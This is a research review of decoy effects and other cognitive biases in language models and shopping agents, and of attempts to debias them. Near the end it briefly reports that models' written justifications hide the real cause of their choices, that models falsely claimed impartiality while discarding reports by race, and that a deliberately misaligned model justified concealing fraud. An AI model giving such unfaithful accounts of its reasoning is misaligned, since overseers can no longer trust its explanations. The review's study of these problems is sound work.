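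That test treats the 600 answers as independent, but GPT-4 often gave nearly the same answer every time it saw the candidates in a particular order. In one order of the nursing candidates, the target's share went from almost zero without the decoy to almost 100% with it. A complete switch in one of the six orders raises the target's average share by 17 percentage points, so a highly significant result can depend on a single order.

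The researchers then tested decoys with every combination of the two qualifications. A decoy dominated by only the target or only the competitor generally helped the candidate that dominated it, while a decoy dominated by both had little influence. When both qualifications were measured in years of experience, the effect was strongest for decoys that were worse than the target on both. When one qualification was a degree, it was strongest for decoys with the same degree as the target. Giving the decoy the target's degree also produced an effect for the mechanical engineer, where GPT-4 had shown none.

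The researchers also tested candidates who were better than the target but had no work permit, so the recruiter could not hire them. These candidates, known as phantom decoys, also tended to help the target, though less consistently.

### The decoy's gender

The prompts signalled gender only through "his" or "her". With GPT-3.5, the decoy increased the target's share only when the decoy and target had the same gender. The effect of the decoy's gender was consistent across the six jobs, averaging about twice its standard deviation between jobs for both male and female targets. For two jobs, adding a man who was inferior to the female target made GPT-3.5 less likely to choose her.

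GPT-4 showed no significant difference on average, with corresponding figures of 0.07 and 0.19 standard deviations. The average may hide differences between jobs. The decoy's gender did not matter for three jobs, but for the other three, the decoy worked better when its gender matched both the target's gender and the most common gender in the occupation. Six jobs are too few to show whether this pattern holds more widely.

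Valkanova and Yordanov point out that such a bias gives applicants a reason to send a second, fake CV that is slightly worse than their real one. A database that keeps an applicant's old CV beside the new one could also create a decoy by accident. An employer might also mistake the decoy effect for a plain preference for men or women, because a decoy can work better when it shares the target's gender.

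### A warning that contained the remedies

Valkanova and Yordanov also added a long warning to the prompt. In it, they defined the decoy effect, gave an example with three interpreters, and told the model to set its criteria before looking at the candidates, compare them in pairs, ignore any candidate dominated by another, and take its time.

The warning did not significantly reduce the effect in either model. The signs of the test results suggest that the effect was a little smaller with the warning, by 0.58 standard deviations for GPT-3.5 and 0.28 for GPT-4. But with only six jobs, the change would have had to average about 1.65 standard deviations to be significant at the 1% level, so the test could easily have missed a useful benefit. In GPT-4, the warning reduced or reversed the effect for the house cleaner and the social psychologist but slightly increased it for other jobs.

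The prompt still told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out criteria or work through pairs before choosing. The experiment therefore tested whether reading about the remedies helps, not whether carrying them out does. Rewriting the description of the recruiter made no significant difference either, though the four versions ranged from one short sentence to a paragraph about fairness and precision.

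### Decoy tests since 2025

Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested several GPT models and found the decoy effect, its reverse (in which a decoy helps the competitor), and the similarity and compromise effects. The pattern across decoy positions differed somewhat from the pattern in people. Added options still affected the models' responses when the researchers asked for suggestions, or for a list of pros and cons, instead of a decision. Many people ask a model for advice and make the final choice themselves, so a decoy could influence them through the model's advice.

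*A Study of Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models in Decision-Making Scenarios* also reports a decoy effect in OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini. It appeared in a journal for student research and used a temperature of zero, so it adds only modest support.

In a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Economics*, Kevin Bösch studied the decoy effect in agents that control a computer, reading and clicking on web pages as a shopper would. *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) lists the paper among the studies showing that such agents are susceptible to nudges and deceptive designs. On the web, unlike in a short list in a prompt, an agent may have to scroll or open several pages to see every product. A decoy cannot affect the agent's choice if the agent never reaches it, but the agent may be unlikely to miss one shown beside the target.

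Two other studies tested the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) checked models against six principles of rational choice and found that they followed this one least well. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that picks from a list without generating text, and found that adding options shifted the odds between the existing ones. The similarity effect also violates this principle, so a violation is not always a decoy effect.

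### Ratings, prices and sales messages

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran more than 80,000 shopping trials with 17 models in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, but did not test decoys. In each of the main trials, an agent opened two product pages in a simulated shop and put one product in the cart. The researchers sometimes added a nudge to one page, such as "This product is a best seller!" For comparison, 30 people each made 50 choices from the same pairs.

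The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of selection, for people and for five of the models.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge | Seen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | −9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | −2.0 |
| o4 Mini | 81.2 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 11.1 |
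| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 88.8 |

Ratings influenced most models far more than they influenced people. GPT-4.1 Nano was an exception because it almost always chose the first product shown. Nudges had a smaller effect on nine of the 17 models than on people, so the results do not support Cherep and colleagues' claim that the models were more susceptible than people on every dimension. The effect of nudges on models grew when both products had the same rating and price, reaching 53.3 points for GPT-5, but people did not take that version of the test.

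The comparison is also between one model, asked many times, and a group of people with different tastes. Suppose 16 of 30 shoppers always choose the higher-rated product and the other 14 always choose the lower-rated one because it is cheaper. Each shopper is as consistent as any model, but the group splits 53% to 47% and seems almost indifferent to ratings. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to measure how strongly each person responds before averaging across the group.

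A strong response to ratings does not make a model vulnerable to decoys, and may protect it. A model that always buys the highest-rated beer will choose the $2.60 one whether or not a $2.20 beer rated 40 is also available. That rule may suit a particular shopper poorly, but it satisfies both regularity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A decoy can more easily influence a model that weighs price against quality.

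Kaltenpoth and colleagues ran a similar experiment in a simulated grocery shop with three decision models, including Jev. Without a nudge, each model chose the target product 47% to 49% of the time. When the shop had already selected that product, every model chose it at least 97.5% of the time. A label saying it had the highest customer satisfaction raised its share to between 75% and 96%. The experiment shows that the shop's design can steer the models, but it didn't test whether a decoy can, because the products had no dominated alternative.

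### Eight biases in 45 models

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) collected more than 2.8 million answers from 45 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. They tested eight biases, among them anchoring, framing and confirmation bias, but not the decoy effect. Psychologists helped write 220 scenarios, which a program expanded into 27,500 prompts for each model by changing details and varying the amount of background. The models' average rate of biased answers ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%.

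Larger models tended to give fewer biased answers. More detailed prompts also reduced most of the eight biases. They reduced availability bias, the tendency to judge something likely because it comes easily to mind, by up to 14.9%. But they increased overattribution, the tendency to explain behaviour by someone's character instead of their situation, by up to 8.8%. A single bias score would have hidden this difference. Because the effect of detail varied between biases, it would be unsafe to assume that more detailed prompts also reduce the decoy effect.

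The study also measures bias differently from decoy experiments. Knipper and colleagues labelled certain answers as biased and counted them, without a control version of each scenario. In one example, someone can take 100 coins for certain or gamble on an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so the researchers count taking the 100 coins as biased, though a cautious person could reasonably prefer the certain payment. Decoy experiments avoid this problem because researchers only need to check whether adding the third beer changed the choice, without deciding which beer is right.

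### Other explanations for the effect

The simplest alternative explanation is that the models prefer certain positions or letters. A menu with a decoy has a third position and letter that the two-option menu lacks, so the menus differ in more than the quality of their options, even with full rotation. Valkanova and Yordanov largely rule out this explanation by varying how the decoy compares with the other two options. A third candidate worse than both others had little influence, and the effect changed direction when the competitor dominated the decoy. A general preference for certain positions would not produce either result.

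A model's familiarity with the decoy effect is harder to rule out. The effect appears in textbooks and popular articles, so a model may have read about menus like these and learned which option people are expected to choose. It may also recognise a famous example and correct for the decoy, which would make it look more resistant than it is. Researchers can reduce both risks by inventing new products. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* did this in its tests of models built to imitate particular people.

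 The researchers behind that 2025 paper developed the products themselves, so the models could not have met them in training.

The hiring study offers some evidence that familiarity with published examples does not fully explain the decoy effect. The effect varied in an orderly way across dozens of decoy positions, few of which match any published example. It also remained when a warning named it and explained how to recognise it, so information about the bias was evidently not enough for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to avoid it when they had to answer with one letter.

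A model may also have learned human preferences from text that people wrote or answers that they rewarded. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tested whether ChatGPT and Qwen, a Chinese model, copy a human preference for one currency over another. The models followed the preference in 37.5% of runs when doing so did not reduce the expected payment. When it halved the expected payment, they still chose the safe option in the currency that people prefer in 17.0% of runs. If models learn the decoy effect in the same way, it may also weaken as the target becomes a worse choice, as it did among Farmer and colleagues' participants. The rise in Itzhak and colleagues' scores after tuning is also consistent with models learning human preferences, but it is weak evidence because tuning changes much else about a model.

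When a model's choices resemble people's, the cause may still be different. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between standard and premium products. They described some purchases as a treat, to suggest pleasure, and others as routine, to suggest practical use. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the purchase was described as a treat.

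In one theory of human choice, such shifts happen because a treat makes people care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the analysed combinations of model and description showed both changes. The experiment had no decoys, but its result is a reason for caution about using remedies designed around human thinking on AI models. Accountability might strengthen the decoy effect in people because they want a reason to give an audience, but a model could show the same effect without that motive. Deleting the decoy before the model is given the menu does not require knowing what causes the effect.

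### Models without a decoy test

No decoy test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in late 2026, appears to have been published, though one may exist. Most of the direct tests used OpenAI models, so Claude and Gemini models have had little attention. The recent studies of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are about influences other than decoys.

Older results are a poor guide to these models. In Itzhak and colleagues' tests, the average score rose from −16 to 3 points between versions of GPT-3, and GPT-4 scored 21.5. These scores don't show whether the effect has since grown, shrunk or disappeared. A new test would cost little compared with human research because it wouldn't require recruiting thousands of participants. It would need to use dozens of unfamiliar products, present the options in every order, and include a third option worse than both of the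 others as an extra control.

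## Experiments on debiasing AI with instructions and longer reasoning

Removing a decoy before the model sees the options works only if someone controls those options. An AI agent that shops on the open web finds its own, so its user may prefer to change how the model handles them. The user could warn the model about bias, give it a procedure to follow or let it reason for longer. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on biases other than the decoy effect. The results vary so much between biases and models that success with one bias or model is only weak evidence that a method will work on decoys.

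### Assigned personalities and a one-line warning

He and Liu (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, did include decoys. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. Before each choice, they told the model to adopt one of the five traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality, such as conscientiousness (being organised and responsible). The model then chose between options such as phones or job candidates, with or without a decoy. The table shows how many percentage points the decoy added to the target's share.

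| Assigned trait | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | −38.5 | 12.8 | 10.3 |
| Extraversion | 5.2 | −17.2 | 13.2 | 24.9 |
| Agreeableness | 15.2 | −6.6 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| Conscientiousness | 22.8 | −20.1 | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| Neuroticism | 7.0 | −10.7 | −14.7 | 2.1 |
| Openness | 6.1 | −13.2 | 0.6 | 4.6 |

No trait consistently reduced the effect across models. Conscientiousness roughly halved it in the two Llama models but made it six times as large in GPT-4o. Telling GPT-4o to be the opposite of conscientious also increased the effect, by 9 points, which suggests that the instruction disrupted the model's answers in some way unrelated to carefulness.

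Some of the decoys may not have been worse than the target. In the sample phone menu, the target costs $800 or $900 and the decoy $600, $850 or $1,000. The target's battery holds 3,000 or 4,000 mAh and the decoy's 2,500 or 3,500. If He and Liu combined these values freely, the target dominated the decoy, with both a lower price and a larger battery, on only three menus in eight. A $600 decoy with the same camera and memory as the target may be good value and so take choices from it. That could explain part of GPT-4o-mini's large negative score.

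He and Liu also added the sentence "Be mindful of not being biased by cognitive bias" to the prompt. This reduced some biases and increased others, depending on the model and its assigned personality, and worked best overall in models told to be conscientious. The model still has to work out which bias might be present and what to do about it. A more detailed warning may not be enough either. The long warning in the 2024 hiring study explained the decoy effect but did not significantly reduce it.

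### Asking a model to be careful

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, compared several instructions meant to reduce anchoring, using 100 questions. In 60, the model first answered whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a given figure, and then estimated the quantity. In the other 40, it received an irrelevant number, such as the one a slot machine had stopped on, before estimating something like the weight of a pelican.

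The researchers asked each question 100 times per condition. They counted a question as anchored if the number shifted the answers significantly and by more than a set amount. The table shows the share of anchored questions for two small open models.

| Instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Think carefully before answering | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Use a piece of background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
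| Improve on a first answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Set a standard first, then answer | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Asking the models to be careful helped neither, and a second attempt made both slightly worse. Setting a standard first helped both models on questions with a related anchor, where the share fell from 38% to 19% for Llama and from 43% to 35% for Qwen. But on questions with an irrelevant number, the share rose from 29% to 33% for Llama and from 35% to 50% for Qwen. There were so few questions of each kind that some of these changes may be due to chance.

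The experiment had no decoys. Setting a standard resembles fixing criteria in advance, but the model set its standard after receiving the question. Similarly, if a shopper writes down what matters after seeing all three beers, the decoy may already have influenced the list.

### Instructions matched to the type of bias

A general instruction to be careful may fail because different biases need different advice. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided biases into four families and wrote a separate instruction for each. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The last column gives the average change across the three models.

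| Family | What it covers | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Errors in estimating probabilities and making decisions, such as anchoring | Think carefully and use only objective facts | Accuracy fell by 4.4 points |
| Information processing | The form or order of information changes the judgment | Judge the content and ignore the order | Accuracy fell by 1.1 points |
| Social | Stereotypes or existing beliefs distort how evidence is read | Use only the given facts and avoid stereotypes | Accuracy rose by 5.9 points |
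| Response | Habits acquired in model training, such as picking the first option | A note that the options are in random order | Independence from position rose by 40.5 points |

The large gain for response biases is hard to attribute to the instruction, because the version with the instruction also shuffled the options. Without the instruction, the models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. One question asked whether living standards would get better, stay the same or get worse, in that order. A model that always answered "get better" would pick the first option every time, and shuffling would lower that rate without changing its answer.

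The worse results for judgment biases are also less clear than they look. In one scenario, the model estimated how likely a new cleaning product was to succeed, either with or without being told that a competitor had just successfully launched a similar one. The model was scored as accurate if it gave the same answer in both cases. But a competitor's success is some evidence that the product will sell, so a model following the instruction to use objective facts might reasonably have raised its estimate.

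Within the judgment family, the instruction reduced biases related to framing but increased some in financial reasoning, such as mental accounting (treating money differently depending on its source or purpose). The benchmark's 11 categories of bias did not include decoys. Decoys would fit partly in the judgment family, because they affect a decision, and partly in information processing, because they work through comparison. On average, neither family's instructions helped.

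### Changing a model's internal activations

Huang, Zhang and colleagues then tried to reduce the same biases without relying on the model to follow advice. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded these for pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a mental shortcut was described as reliable or unreliable. The average difference between the two sets of activations gave a direction associated with trusting the shortcut. While the model was answering, they subtracted a multiple of that direction from its activations.

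The method reduced the share of biased responses by 26% to 32% at the best settings. It needs access to a model's internals, so the experiments used only Llama and Qwen. They tested 31 strengths at three layers for each model, with 100 examples per family. If the best settings were chosen on the same examples used to measure the reduction, the true benefit is probably smaller.

A larger problem is that subtracting a random direction also reduced bias. The learned directions did better by only 1.6%, and a direction learned from one family worked about as well on the others. Much of the reduction may therefore come from disturbing the model's usual processing rather than from removing a particular bias. Across 25 tests of general ability, subtraction lowered Llama's average score by less than one percentage point, but it lowered Qwen's by 19 points at the settings for judgment biases and 11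 at those for information processing.

People who use a commercial model through its website cannot apply this method. A developer could try it on the decoy effect by contrasting prompts that recommend choosing an option because it beats a third one with prompts that warn against doing so. The test would need a random direction as a control, because anything that makes the answers more erratic will also shrink the decoy effect. Guessing probably had this result among students who had two seconds to choose.

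### Turning human exercises into steps for a model

Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, adapted five exercises that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people, turning each into a three-step procedure.

- Stereotype replacement: recognise a stereotype, consider why it may be wrong and replace it with something neutral or based on evidence.
- Counter-stereotypical imaging: recognise a stereotype, imagine a person who contradicts it and fill in details about them.
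- Individuation: attend to the individual, gather details about them and adjust the first judgment.
- Perspective taking: adopt the person's viewpoint, simulate what they might think or feel and use it in the answer.
- Positive contact: recall a good interaction with a member of the group, describe it and use it to question the stereotype.

The researchers applied these procedures in three ways. The first was to put the steps in the prompt, with or without a worked example. The second was to train the model further on 500 worked examples mixed with 100 ordinary ones. The third was to have the model answer freely and then revise its answer by following the steps. They tested these procedures and eleven earlier debiasing methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5 27B, using five benchmarks of social bias.

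Revision, with and without the extra training, took the top two places in the average ranking for every model. In the best case, the average bias score was 2%, with 90% accuracy on separate reasoning tests. Bias also fell by up to 14.8 percentage points on social characteristics that the training examples had not covered. Training without revision helped only a little, and adding a worked example to the prompt did not consistently improve on the steps alone.

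The five exercises gave similar results. Positive contact was among the best, although a language model has no past friendships to recall and must invent one. Raj and colleagues credit the psychological approach as a whole, but the similar results also fit a simpler explanation, that checking a finished answer for stereotypes matters more than which exercise is used to correct it.

All the outcomes measured social bias, so they aren't direct evidence about decoys. A shopping model could make a similar revision by naming any dominated option, crossing it out and comparing the remaining ones again. This might be harder to get right than a check for stereotypes, because a remark about a social group is visible in the model's answer, whereas "I would take the cheap beer" contains no sign of a decoy. The model would have to go back to the menu, and it might then confirm its first choice. When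 Huang, Bie and colleagues asked two models for a better answer without saying what to look for, anchoring got worse in both.

### Longer reasoning and other biases

Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before answering, and users can often set how much they reason this way. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether more reasoning reduces bias in seven models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The 30 scenarios covered anchoring, framing, loss aversion, availability, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing project), but none included decoys. Each scenario had one version with a biasing detail and one without, and the bias score was the shift in the answer between the two versions as a fraction of the scale.

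Kraishan compared models that reason with versions that do not, and found that the size of the bias was slightly larger with reasoning, by 0.031. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.010 to 0.074, so reasoning is unlikely to reduce bias much on average. Bias also did not reliably shrink as a model wrote more. Anchoring was the only bias that clearly moved answers in the same direction as it moves people's, by 16% of the scale on average. Framing moved them in the opposite direction, by 34%.

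The amount of reasoning was hard to control. Kraishan set limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 437 to 620 tokens, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about very long reasoning, and it shows why researchers should record how much a model actually wrote.

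Kraishan got slightly better results by telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five anchoring questions, but the drop was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the effect, and was not quite significant.

Writing out reasons can also strengthen a bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* compared the choices of four small models with and without a written explanation beforehand. The explanations strengthened the preference for options in a particular position in three models and reversed its direction in the fourth. A test of whether reasoning reduces the decoy effect would therefore need to rotate the options at every reasoning setting, because the position bias may change along with the decoy effect.

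Reasoning has helped when a question has a right answer that the model can work out. In *More or Less Wrong* (2025), models compared quantities, such as how much two people spend, after reading a sentence that hinted at "more" or "less". Step-by-step reasoning reduced the errors caused by the hint, though less so when the model had to put its reasoning and answer into fixed fields. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports mixed results from asking models for several estimates, so more output does not always help. A decoy menu with two equally good options has no right answer, so it lacks what made reasoning useful in the spending questions.

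### Shopping agents with reasoning switched on

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments on reasoning. The researchers asked 3,600 agents to buy groceries for a meal with friends. Each agent opened a simulated online shop in a browser and picked one of two products in each of six categories, making 21,600 choices in total. The agents ran on six models, a larger and a smaller one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

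A third of the agents saw a plain shop, a third found one product in each category already selected, and a third saw a label for the highest customer satisfaction. Kaltenpoth and colleagues used the same two nudges. Half of each group had reasoning switched off and half had it set to high, giving 100 agents for each combination of model, shop and reasoning setting. The researchers varied which product they promoted, so the promoted product's share would be 50% if the nudge had no effect.

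Agents chose the preselected product an estimated 92% of the time with reasoning off and 86% with high reasoning. For the labelled product, the estimate rose from 96% to 98%. High reasoning multiplied the odds of keeping the default by 0.51 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.62) and the odds of following the label by 1.71 (1.26 to 2.20). The increase in odds for the label amounted to only two percentage points because nearly every agent already followed it with reasoning off. Without a nudge, reasoning made no clear difference.

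These averages combine models with very different results. The table shows estimates for each model. The figures for Gemini under the label were calculated from the published coefficients.

| Model | Preselected, reasoning off → high | Satisfaction label, reasoning off → high |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% → 73% | 99.7% → 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% → 88% | 91% → 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% → 48% | 98% → 98% |
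| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% → 88% | 83% → 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% → 90% | 100% → 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% → 99% | 97% → almost 100% |

Reasoning eliminated the effect of the default in Gemini 3.5 Flash and weakened it in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It made no clear difference in the other three models. With reasoning, the label became clearly more influential only in GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and slightly less influential in GPT-5.4.

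Halimeh and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly reduces the effect of defaults in larger models and mainly increases social influence on smaller ones. They call this tentative because they did not predict it and tested only three larger and three smaller models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the larger models, kept the default almost as often with reasoning as without. Several models also followed the label so consistently without reasoning that reasoning could not have increased its influence.

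The researchers explain the opposite effects with a theory of human thought, in which a default works automatically, so reflection can override it, while a statement about other customers works only if someone considers it. A simpler explanation is that an agent that follows the customer satisfaction label more often after reasoning may be using the available evidence better. Each product had only a picture and a short description, and high customer satisfaction is a fairly good reason to buy one brand of pasta over another. A preselected box is much weaker evidence of quality, so relying on it less is easier to call an improvement.

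### Why this is the nearest test of delay

Delay alone has no effect on a language model, because if a program holds the options for ten minutes before passing them on, the model receives the same text and has neither reconsidered nor forgotten anything. The closest equivalent is to have the model write more between reading the options and choosing one, which Halimeh and colleagues did on a large scale. This is still closer to making people think than to making them wait. All the options stay available to the model, so a decoy cannot fade from memory as it might for a shopper who sleeps on the decision.

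Their result does not show how reasoning changes the decoy effect, because each category had two products and no dominated third. A decoy resembles both nudges. It should not affect the choice between the other two products, just as a preselected box should not, and a model that reasons may recognise this and ignore the decoy. But a decoy also supplies a true statement that sounds like a reason to buy, as the satisfaction label does, because the target beats another product on the shelf. A model that reasons for longer has more opportunity to find that statement and use it, as Simonson's students did when they thought aloud.

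Comparing only two reasoning settings could also miss the pattern that Gaudeul and Crosetto found in people, where the decoy effect grew for a few seconds and then declined. If the same happened in a model, the effect might be similar with no reasoning and high reasoning but larger at a level in between. A test would need at least three levels of reasoning that differ in the text the model actually writes. It should also include menus where one option is clearly better, because the decline in people depended on their being able to calculate which offer was cheaper.

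### Telling a model that it will be judged

A user can tell a model that a manager will audit its choice, or that it may later regret the choice. The model has no job or reputation to lose, but it might copy the way people choose when they are held accountable. That would be a poor way to reduce the decoy effect, since accountability has never clearly reduced it in people.

Evidence on such instructions is sparse and indirect. The most relevant paper, *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026), studied trust and did not use decoys. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic judged which of two urns a coloured chip had come from. Each model saw one chip and received another participant's report about a second. The report was true 80% of the time, but the models were not told this. Each model also estimated the participant's reliability,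 with 50% meaning that the report carried no information.

The largest gap was in a model that discarded reports in this way 46% of the time when the prompt described the participant as Black and 9% of the time when it described the participant as white. Simple instructions made the problem worse. Warning the models that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled how often they discarded them. Telling the models to treat the description as irrelevant led them to discard most reports, including those from participants with no description. The bias also grew with reasoning effort.

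Scoring the models worked better. In a twelve-round version, the models were scored on their trust and told after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the racial gap in trust was below 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale in four of the five model configurations tested.

This resembles accountability for outcomes, but each round also gave the models more useful information about how reliable the participant was, which the threat of an audit alone does not provide. Such feedback would be difficult to arrange for the standard decoy menu, which has no right answer, but it could work with gambles of different expected value, like those in Farmer and colleagues' experiments.

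The regret warning is more promising, since it reduced the decoy effect among the students Connolly and colleagues tested. However, telling a model that it may wish it had picked another option might work merely as a hint to avoid the obvious winner. A test should therefore include menus where the target really is better, to see whether the model rejects it there too. It should also compare the regret warning with an audit message and a neutral message of the same length.

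Such a test also has to separate the effect of being judged from the effect of giving reasons. A model writes its answer in order, so an explanation can change the choice, for better or worse, only if it comes first and becomes part of the text from which the model produces that choice. An instruction to "justify your choice" doesn't specify the order, so two models could follow it in ways that have quite different effects.

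### What a written justification can leave out

Even when a model writes its explanation before its answer, the explanation may omit what produced the answer. Kraishan describes two studies of this problem. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models' step-by-step explanations could rationalise answers that depended on cues the explanations never mentioned. Chen and colleagues later found that when hints influenced reasoning models, the models mentioned those hints less than half the time.

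In the urn experiment, for example, models discarded the same report in 77% of sessions when the prompt described the participant as a Black elementary-school boy and in 17% when it described him as white. They justified these decisions by claiming to be impartial, saying, for instance, that they had not used the participant's race or age. Someone reading one of these explanations would find it fair, because the bias is visible only when sessions with different descriptions are compared.

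The wording of a model's explanation may also reflect its training more than the decision it is explaining. In *Follow the Norm* (2026), keyword frequencies in three models' explanations correlated strongly with those in the models' fine-tuning data (0.76 to 0.90). One model that the researchers had deliberately misaligned justified concealing fraud with phrases such as "setting boundaries".

A model's explanation can sometimes help reveal bias. Huang, Bie and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor more often on questions where the anchor had shifted the model's answers, so a reviewer could treat such a mention as a warning sign. Forbidding the model from mentioning the anchor would be a mistake, because that might remove the warning sign without reducing the bias.

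The same problem arises with decoys. A model that picks the $1.80 beer might write that 20 points of quality are not worth another 80 cents. That reason is sensible with or without the third beer on the menu, so it doesn't show whether the model would have chosen the same beer without the decoy. A reviewer can find out by asking the model to choose between only the two good beers, several times and in both orders.

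## Experiments on structured criteria and separate scoring in AI

An instruction to the model leaves the decoy among the options it compares, but a different procedure can remove it from the comparison. A program can ask the model about one option at a time, or have it score every option on criteria set in advance. Asking about each option separately stops the options from influencing each other but reduces accuracy somewhat. The evidence on fixed criteria is more mixed, and most of it comes from models that grade texts, with no decoy present.

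### Adding an option to Jev's list

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, a pre-registered study from October 2026, is the most detailed test of how an added option changes a model's probabilities. The researchers made 299,463 calls to Jev, a model that gives a probability for each listed option, to label short texts such as customers' questions to a bank. Each text had one right label. The researchers asked Jev to choose between that label and the wrong label to which it gave the highest probability, then added a third label and asked again.

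Suppose Jev gives the right label 67% and the rival 33%, odds of 2 to 1. If a third label is added and takes 10%, and the others fall to 60% and 30%, the odds are still 2 to 1, as the independence of irrelevant alternatives requires. If the right label instead gets 60% and the other two get 20% each, its odds against the rival rise to 3 to 1. The study measures the change in the natural logarithm of the odds, which in this second case is ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.41. Zero means no change, and doubling and halving the odds give shifts of equal size in opposite directions.

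The table covers the difficult texts in the two main data sets, meaning those where both original labels got at least 5%. The typical shift ignores direction and excludes variation between identical calls. In the last column, a positive number favours the right label.

| Added label | Typical shift | Average shift, added label last |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated topic | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 |
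| Similar to the right label | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 |
| Similar to the rival | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the rival | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 |

Every added label shifted the odds. A shift of 0.2 multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.2, and a shift of 0.5 by about 1.7. Even a label for an unrelated topic shifted them, although Jev gave that label at most 0.1% of the probability. Apart from the paraphrase, added labels seldom changed Jev's top choice. They changed it for 5% to 6% of the banking questions, compared with 1% when the same call was repeated. The shifts in the odds grew with the length of the list and reached about 1.0 at 255 options.

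A label similar to the rival drew probability from the rival, as in the similarity effect, and raised the right label's odds by about 10%. In the human decoy effect, a decoy helps the option it resembles, which here would have moved the odds towards the rival.

The added label's position also mattered. When it came first on the list, it favoured the correct label by 0.10 if it resembled that label and by 0.18 if it resembled the rival. Subtracting one figure from the other removes any general tilt towards the correct label, and the remaining difference of 0.08 still runs in the opposite direction to the decoy effect.

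However, none of the added labels was a true decoy, because labels for banking questions have no price or quality on which one could dominate another. The researchers list a test with dominated options as future work, so Jev may still respond to an inferior beer as people do.

### One yes/no question per option

The researchers then asked Jev a separate yes/no question about each label instead of showing it a list. Adding labels now changed the ratio between two labels' yes-probabilities by less than 0.02 on the logarithmic scale. But taking the label with the highest yes-probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than having Jev choose from a list of the same labels. The gap was wider for long lists. With 128 labels, accuracy was 69% with separate questions and 85% with the list.

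The first result follows from the procedure. A question about one label doesn't mention the others, so they can influence the answer only if questions sent in the same call affect each other. The study found that they did not, as adding up to 128 unrelated questions to a call changed Jev's average probability for the right label by less than 0.001.

The loss of accuracy probably arises because seeing the other labels in a list helps to clarify what each one means. Suppose a customer asks why a new card hasn't come. "Card delivery" and "card problem" would both get a yes if judged separately, since neither question mentions the other label. When the two are shown together, "card delivery" is clearly better because it is more specific. Ties explain little of the loss, since they occurred in only 3.9% of calls.

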